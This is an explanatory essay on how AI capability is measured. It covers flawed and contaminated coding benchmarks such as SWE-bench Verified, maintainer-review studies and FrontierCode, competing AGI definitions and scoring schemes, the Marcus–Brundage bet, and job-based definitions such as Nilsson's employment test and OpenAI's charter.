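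OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after asking experts to check 1,699 problems from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 didn't reliably solve. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one case, a patch could pass only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, although a programmer could fix the problem without it. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

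The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, so we shouldn't assume that 59.4% of the others are faulty too.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't call for. The model's written reasoning shows it knew from the release notes that a later version of the software had added this parameter. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike it, but these examples are convincing.

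OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Pass rates on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken ones. Some of those broken tasks probably have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

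Automatic tests can therefore fail correct code and pass incorrect code, so passing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for code to be correct. What a pass shows about the model that wrote the code is a separate question.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge into it. They may reject a working patch because it is hard to read, has no documentation or ignores the project's conventions.

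METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether code that passes tests is also ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, and its patches passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with 1.3 hours for a human to do a typical task from scratch, so the model had probably still saved some work.

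METR (2026) then ran a larger comparison in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for SWE-bench Verified problems without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

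Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some over style, but others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, the study shows that a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can't necessarily resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided.

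Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. A patch scores zero if it has any of the task's "blockers", which are faults that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Otherwise it earns points for meeting a weighted list of requirements.

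One check requires the model to write tests that fail on the old, broken code, which shows that they detect the problem. Another penalises patches that change more than they need to. A language model judges readability and style. The task's author also tries to pass the checks with bad code, as a lazy programmer might, and then writes a good but unconventional solution to make sure that it passes.

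In one task, the model must create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program would still behave correctly, so automatic tests would miss the mistake. A good maintainer would catch it, because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

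Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode in October, with larger tasks and more blockers. The new version also tests thoroughness more. If the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

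These scores may make the models look worse than they are. Even a mergeable patch can lose points, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score. Lu and colleagues gave no score for human programmers, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches they saw. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, partly because reviewers had found faults in the originals. Models on this benchmark may therefore have to meet a higher standard than many human contributors did.

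Outsiders also can't check most of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but it labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

### What rising scores are good for

Benchmark scores are still informative, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. This is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 133 in September 2024. The common factor behind these scores may mostly be model size, as Kearns's analysis suggested. That matters for deciding whether the factor is intelligence, but much less for predicting how a model will score on another test.

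Cognition's own results show that such predictions are useful but can fail. Each score in the table is the model's best across levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
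| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94, where 1 would mean that either score predicts the other perfectly. But SWE-2, Cognition's own model, falls from third place to sixth. It was less than five points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version and is almost 22 points behind on the newer one. The older scores alone would have wrongly suggested that SWE-2 was nearly as good as the best models.

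Cognition's improvement did carry over, though. It built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further on programming, and SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version of the test and 6.2 on the new one. The scores were good evidence that the training had worked, even though they didn't reliably show how close SWE-2 was to the best models.

A strong correlation can also depend on comparing good models with bad ones. Height predicts basketball ability fairly well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives seven models' scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench, another test of computer work. The correlation between the versions is about 0.6, but it drops to about 0.3 without the weakest model. The other six score between 88% and 93% on the older version and between 20% and 58% on the newer one. Seven models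 are too few to calculate the correlation precisely, but the older version was clearly of little use for ranking the best models.

The correlations are also between benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues found that models' ARC-AGI results didn't reliably predict their performance on more practical tasks, such as extracting names and other details from text. Even a perfect correlation between two automatically graded tests wouldn't show whether maintainers would accept a model's code.

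Some evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests that the gains are real. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. In a second experiment, which began that August with newer tools, many more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR 2026). METR concluded that the experiment probably underestimated how much AI speeds people up, since those who declined may be the ones it helps most. Their reluctance is what we would expect if the tools had become more useful as the scores rose, though it isn't proof, because people can be attached to a tool that doesn't save them time.

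Higher scores on several new tests with hidden questions are good evidence that one model is better than another at similar work. They are much weaker evidence that the higher-scoring model can do a given share of that work, and weaker still that it has the other abilities of a person with the same score. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. The human fixes in METR's sample changed an average of about 17 lines, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can design a large system.

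Newer tests are closer to real work. Epoch AI's MirrorCode gives a model up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for each attempt to produce a program. Epoch AI expects the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to code the models haven't seen. Researchers could check this by recording a prediction based on the MirrorCode scores, then giving the same models work from private projects and having those projects' maintainers judge the results.

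## Scoring many abilities at once: the ten-ability definition and the ten-task bet

A pocket calculator passes an arithmetic test and dictionary software wins a spelling contest, but each would fail the other's test. Requiring both tests would rule out both machines, although neither test is sufficient for intelligence by itself. A set of weak tests can therefore be much stronger than any one of them, as long as different unintelligent machines pass different tests. The set may still not be sufficient, because a phone with calculator and dictionary apps would pass both tests. A longer list is harder to pass by combining programs in this way, and researchers have recently drawn up several lists meant to cover general intelligence as a whole.

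### Ten abilities

The most detailed of these definitions comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and it takes its account of what such an adult can do from psychology. For over a century, psychologists have given people large collections of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow, arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

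One standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of these, most of them physical or sensory, such as touch and smell. They rearrange the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
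|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday | 0 | 0 |
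| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition describes tasks without fixing the questions. An evaluator can use whatever good tests exist at the time, so a leaked dataset doesn't make the definition unusable. But two careful evaluators could give the same model different totals, a drawback Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

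A total of 100 is harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that score describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat. A deaf graduate would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. So the definition requires full marks for AGI, even though a person can be as intelligent as a typical educated adult without them.

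Full marks might not be sufficient either, because the theory behind the list is based on differences in people's test scores. A statistical study of why some runners are faster than others wouldn't discover that running takes legs, because all the runners have them. Similarly, a mental ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree would hardly show up in a century of test scores, and a machine might lack it.

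As with exams, good marks are also weaker evidence about a machine's untested abilities than about a person's. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, and we can't infer much from such uneven marks about abilities that aren't on the list.

### The missing memory

Both models scored zero on only one ability, storing new memories. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that current models are "frozen" after training, so they learn nothing lasting from the people who use them. Adam Khoja also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI". A new employee who had to be told every morning who the customers were would soon lose the job, even if they were very good at mathematics.

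Developers partly hide the problem by giving models a very long working memory, which can hold a whole project's code or weeks of messages. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", which means using a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They argue that it is expensive, strains the model's attention and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Internet search is another contortion, because it covers for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training.

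Khoja and Hiscott thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough, and they expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps. For example, on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% overall by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

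The 57% figure is now well out of date. GPT-5 lost two points on induction, which means working out a rule from examples. The ARC-AGI puzzles test this ability, and GPT-5.6 has since passed 90% on their second version. But in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap is memory.

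### What an average hides

Khoja's threshold of 95% is useful because a model can't exceed it without getting more than half marks for memory storage. The other nine abilities are worth 90 points at most. At a threshold of 90%, a model could get nothing for storage and still pass. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this case and warn that such a system would have a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

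Fares Fourati thinks the fault lies in adding up the scores at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a general mean:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability *i*, *n* is the number of abilities, and *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the overall score is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As *p* approaches 0, the overall score approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further, the overall score approaches the lowest of the *n* scores. For two abilities at 100% and 25%, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 62.5%, 50% and 40%.

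The two means differ most when a score is zero. A system with nine abilities at 90% and one at 0 has an arithmetic mean of 81%, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean is 0, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Every ability is therefore necessary for a geometric mean above 0, while a system can lack any one of them and still have an arithmetic mean of 81%.

The choice of mean doesn't change what counts as AGI under the original definition. No score can exceed 100%, so the ten scores average 100% only if each of them is 100%, whatever *p* is. The choice of mean affects partial scores, which are the ones people quote. For example, Khoja and Hiscott's article introduces GPT-5 as "halfway to AGI".

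Fourati recalculated the scores, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, and also averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since it scored 0 for memory storage. It is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one-millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. A constant a thousand times smaller would halve the result to 8%, so we can learn almost nothing about GPT-5 from the 16%. The 24% depends much less on the constant, but it does depend on the range of *p*. Averaging over *p* from 0 to 1 would have given about 46%.

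Fourati defends the 24% by noting that it is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. Within a year, later models scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and it would be surprising if their general intelligence had grown by the same proportion.

A more serious problem is that the strict means depend on how we divide up the abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll list that Hendrycks and colleagues started from treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, which they split into two. If we merge the two again, GPT-5 gets 20% for long-term memory. The same model's arithmetic mean over the nine remaining abilities rises only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54%, even with no constant added.

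When Fourati applies the weighted geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero, because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. A tone-deaf person's score would also fall to nearly zero, and if we divide abilities finely enough, almost everyone has a zero somewhere.

### Can one ability stand in for another?

Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a disastrous weakness, but the claim that a system with such a weakness isn't generally intelligent needs a separate argument. Fourati draws a comparison with engineering, where the weakest component often limits the whole machine, and Hendrycks and colleagues likewise compare the mind to an engine. Unlike a car without wheels, though, people with a severe weakness often find another way to do the same thing. Deaf people use sign language and read, and people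 with poor memories keep diaries.

The hardest case for the strict view is a person who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury. Such people can still reason, hold a conversation and do well on many parts of an IQ test. We would call them terribly impaired, but we wouldn't say their general intelligence was zero. But very few of them could do an ordinary office job without constant help, so storing new memories may be necessary for replacing a worker even if it isn't necessary for being intelligent.

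It also matters whether the definition is about what a system can get done or which abilities it has. Hendrycks and colleagues are interested in the underlying abilities, so they see a long record of past conversations as disguising a missing one. Someone who cares only about behaviour should accept the record if it works, and we can test how far it does. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% in a harness that saved its reasoning and summarised its past moves, so such substitutes are good enough for a short game. A fairer test of Hendrycks and colleagues' claim would be a month of work for a client who keeps changing their mind, followed by questions about what the client wanted in the first week.

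### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind researchers have tried two other ways of combining results. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) places each system on a grid by how well it performs and how general it is, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The lowest performance level is "Emerging", which means roughly equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

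The grid's other axis separates narrow systems from general ones. Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are Virtuoso but narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates chatbots from around 2024 as general but only Emerging. On this grid, a machine can be far better than people at one thing and still be further from AGI than a mediocre chatbot.

Generality comes in degrees, so two columns are rather few to describe it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column for systems such as Google's MedGemini, which combine expertise in one field with broader but weaker abilities.

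A general system only has to meet the threshold on most tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system that reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is the grid's "Competent AGI". No single ability is necessary under that rule. A system could fail every task that needs lasting memory and still qualify, if those tasks are a small enough share of the total.

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, use several of these at once. Several of the ten, such as metacognition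 and attention, are not listed separately among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. This is some evidence that neither list is complete, and Burnell and colleagues describe theirs as a starting point.

Burnell and colleagues also propose a stricter comparison with people. They would give each system private tasks that it can't have seen, and give a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school the same tasks, instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. They don't average the ten percentages, so a weakness in one faculty stays visible.

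They say a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If a system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, they would still want "further scrutiny" before drawing conclusions. So they treat every faculty as necessary, and high scores on all ten as strong evidence but not proof.

This is a sensible way to treat a high profile, but each faculty needs a lower pass mark. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". Nearly everyone is below the median on something. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only about one in eleven would be. A pass mark at, say, the fifth percentile would better separate a missing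 ability from an ordinary weakness.

Nobody can apply the procedure in full yet, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where testing has the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These are half of the ten faculties, and they include learning, which Chollet considers the essence of intelligence.

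### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about language models and another co-author of "A Definition of AGI", had already agreed to a much simpler list. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, set out ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters' motives.
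2. Do much the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
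7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, a person betting for money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men have promised to donate their own amounts whatever happens, so the winner only gets to choose where the money goes. Early forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

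Under the bet's terms, ten completely separate systems don't count, so it isn't enough to bundle them the way a phone bundles a calculator and a dictionary. The developers may still adapt a system to each task with a reasonable amount of money and work, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks. A panel of judges decides, and may also consider how general the successful systems are.

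Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but they don't say that eight are necessary, and eight clearly aren't. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert, and four as pushing the limits of the most capable people, so anyone who does eight must do at least two of the hardest four. In a comment on the announcement, a reader objected that few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and that a machine that could would be closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Hardly any human could do eight of the ten, so a win for Marcus wouldn't show that AI is less generally intelligent than an ordinary person.

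A win for Brundage would be more informative, but it wouldn't quite be proof. Eight tasks out of ten are enough to win, so a system could fail both the film and the novel and win without being able to follow a story that any teenager would understand. The tasks also overlap, since whatever makes a model good at writing books probably helps with screenplays, so they provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. None of them directly tests whether a system remembers next month what it learned today, so a model could in principle win the bet for Brundage and still get 0 out of 10 for memory storage.

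In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was an aside by one of the two bettors, not a ruling by the judges. Under the bet's terms, a task counts if it is feasible, even if nobody has tried it, so his remark doesn't show that the systems of the time couldn't do the tasks.

Two of the tasks already looked achievable. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, published the same day, is encouraging for Brundage on the fourth task but doesn't settle it, because the benchmark's games are far simpler than most commercial ones. Marcus suspected that models would do best where someone can verify the answers, which fits the tenth task better than any other. The bettors added an exact pass mark for that task, requiring the system to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

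## Defining AGI by jobs: Nilsson's test, OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

Most of the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet are paid work, such as writing legal briefs, code and screenplays. But Marcus and Brundage chose the ten tasks themselves, and others would have chosen differently. Existing jobs make up a much longer list, which nobody drew up with machines in mind. Some researchers have therefore proposed measuring machine intelligence by the jobs that machines can do, and OpenAI defines AGI by performance at paid work.

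### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, made the best-known proposal of this kind in a 2005 article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the central passage. Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is then the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. For a list of *n* jobs, the score is

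$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if machines can do job *i* acceptably and 0 if they can't.

According to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs. His sample of 22 includes financial examiner, computer programmer and marriage counsellor, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. At least eight of the 22 jobs are manual, so a program without a robot body could do at most 14 (64%), however intelligent it was.

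Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that his test was far too difficult. "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" he replied, pointing out that humans do all of those jobs. Humans do them all collectively, but no single person could. ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% on its games is ambiguous in the same way.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls a long list of jobs a bit "unfair" for this reason, but defends it on the grounds that many unusually able people could probably learn nearly every job on the list if they had a lifetime to spend on each. An AGI, which wouldn't sleep and would hardly forget anything, should be able to learn them much faster.

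This defence works only if the machine learns the jobs, as Nilsson wanted. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his abstract, which argues for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each. But his score would be the same for both approaches. If a thousand teams of engineers each automated one job, $N$ would rise by as much as if a single system had learned all thousand.

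An earlier challenge of Nilsson's comes closer to testing what he wanted to measure. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) recalls that in 1996 he asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. It would have to do any task people might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, or learn it from instruction, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought the builders couldn't foresee every request, so the robot would need to plan and learn for itself.

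The employment test avoids some of the oddities of Turing's. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains that Turing asked whether a machine could pass for a person, whereas Nilsson asked whether it could do the useful things that people do. Faking mistakes in arithmetic wouldn't help a machine pass Nilsson's test. Nor would the slang and short answers that helped GPT-4.5 pass as a nineteen-year-old help it do a job such as washing dishes.

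In his 2010 book, Nilsson mentions that Pat Hayes and Ken Ford had argued against using the Turing test to measure progress. They also rejected human-level AI as a goal, partly because "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than people, however many people there were. He therefore expected that economic pressure would push research towards the abilities his test measures.

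Nilsson's first wording of the employment test required programs to do the jobs. MIRI notes that he then required only the capability to automate those jobs, partly because many of them will disappear, as making buggy whips did. Unemployment figures therefore can't show how well machines score, and someone has to assess what the machines could do, even if nobody uses them for those jobs.

MIRI suggests a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. Passing a human exam is weaker evidence that a machine can do the job than that a person can, so newer benchmarks use samples of real paid work instead.

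Nilsson wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most paid tasks, and in 2010 that it implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that can do what we now pay people to do. Both statements make the ability to do paid work a necessary condition for human-level AI. "Generative AI vs. AGI" takes him to mean that it is also sufficient, so that a system that makes people obsolete in most practical work has human-level intelligence. This is a natural reading, because he offered the test as a replacement for Turing's, but it doesn't follow from the word "imply".

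### OpenAI's charter and the remote employee

OpenAI's 2018 charter made paid work part of the definition of AGI, which it describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson required only acceptable work, while the charter requires a system to outperform humans and to be highly autonomous. But the system has to outperform them only at "most" work, so it could qualify while being useless at many of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

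The charter also seems to weigh work by its value instead of counting jobs. On one interpretation, let $w_i$ be the total that people earn in occupation *i*, and let $b_i$ be 1 if machines outperform people at it and 0 if they don't. Machines then meet the definition when

$$V = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose ten occupations employ equal numbers of workers, and three of them, all well-paid desk occupations, account for 60% of all wages. A system that outperforms people only in those three has a $V$ of 60% and counts as AGI, but its Nilsson score is 30%. If machines could instead do the other seven, the Nilsson score would be 70% and $V$ would be 40%.

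OpenAI has also used a definition that doesn't mention work. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". AI could easily meet one definition without meeting the other. A system might reason better than anyone and still be unable to do most paid work, if much of that work needed hands. A collection of reliable but narrow machines might do most of the work without any of them being smart.

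*Will we ever run out of new jobs?* reports a common expectation that AI agents will soon act as "drop-in remote workers", doing tasks without constant human intervention. An employer would give such a system an email account, access to the firm's files and a manager, as it would a new employee. *Beyond the Turing Test* similarly proposes asking whether an AI can "hold down a job" instead of whether it can think.

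The picture of AGI as a remote employee is more definite than the charter's definition. It leaves out physical work, and it suggests that the AI would do a whole job with about as much supervision as a person would get. It also requires the lasting memory that GPT-5 lacked. But an AI that could replace only remote bookkeepers would not be AGI under the charter, because bookkeeping is a small part of economically valuable work. We still have to decide how many different jobs the remote employee should be able to do.

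### One paralegal, many verdicts

Paralegals, who assist lawyers, are on Nilsson's list. Suppose a paralegal works 40 hours a week and a hypothetical new machine has the abilities in the table.

| Work | Hours a week | The machine's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising documents | 14 | Better than the best paralegals |
| Drafting letters and court forms | 12 | Better than the average paralegal |
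| Calls and emails with clients and witnesses | 9 | Better than the average paralegal |
| Taking papers to court and sorting physical exhibits | 5 | None |

The machine can do 35 of the paralegal's 40 hours of work, or 87.5% if we count tasks by the time they take. If we count whole jobs, it can't replace the paralegal in a firm that has only one, because somebody still has to go to court. But in a firm with eight paralegals, the same machine leaves a total of 40 hours of work, which one person can do, so the other seven jobs disappear.

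Estimates of how many jobs are at risk from automation have differed greatly depending on whether they assess whole occupations or individual tasks. *Principle #2* compares two well-known examples. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They treated each occupation as a single unit and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at risk. Three years later, an OECD study treated jobs as collections of tasks and arrived at 9%. Both figures are too old to tell us much about current AI, but the gap between them illustrates how an occupation may look easy to automate as a whole even though most of the people in it do something each week that a machine can't.

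The machine's 87.5% is enough if the definition requires "most" of the work, but not if it requires 90% or all of it. If we ignore physical work, the machine can do all of the remaining 35 hours, so it could replace a paralegal who worked remotely. Davis warns that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing the same thing people did. In this case, if the courts stopped accepting paper, the machine could do the whole job without becoming any more capable.

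The charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. The machine beats the average paralegal on 35 hours of the week's work but beats the best ones on only 14 hours, or 35% of the job, so it passes when compared with an average worker but not with an expert. Nilsson's "acceptably" is easier to satisfy than either standard, because firms already accept the work of below-average paralegals.

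Cost depends heavily on supervision. Let *w* be what an hour of the paralegal's work costs, *m* what the machine costs to do the same work, *L* the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time, and *s* the extra time, in hours, that the lawyer spends checking the machine. The machine is cheaper if

$$m + sL < w$$

If a paralegal costs $40, the machine $5 and a lawyer $200 an hour, the machine is cheaper only if *s* is below 0.175 hours, or about ten and a half minutes. This counts only the extra checking, because lawyers check their paralegals' work too. If the machine's mistakes were hard to spot and the extra checking took fifteen minutes, the total would be $55, and the firm would do better to keep the paralegal.

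The charter doesn't mention cost, so a system that did the work very well for $1,000 an hour could still meet the definition. It also doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have. A firm that requires a lawyer to approve every letter the system writes probably requires the same of its human paralegals, so this supervision alone may not make the system less autonomous than they are.

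The date of the job description also matters. If firms buy the machine and reorganise so that paralegals spend 30 hours a week in court or sitting with anxious clients, the machine that could do 87.5% of the old job can do only 25% of the new one. Nilsson's buggy-whip example suggests fixing the list of jobs at some date, so that machines still get credit for work they have taken over. But the date can't be too early. Most Americans in 1800 worked on farms, so on a list from that year the tractor and the combine harvester would count as major progress towards AGI.

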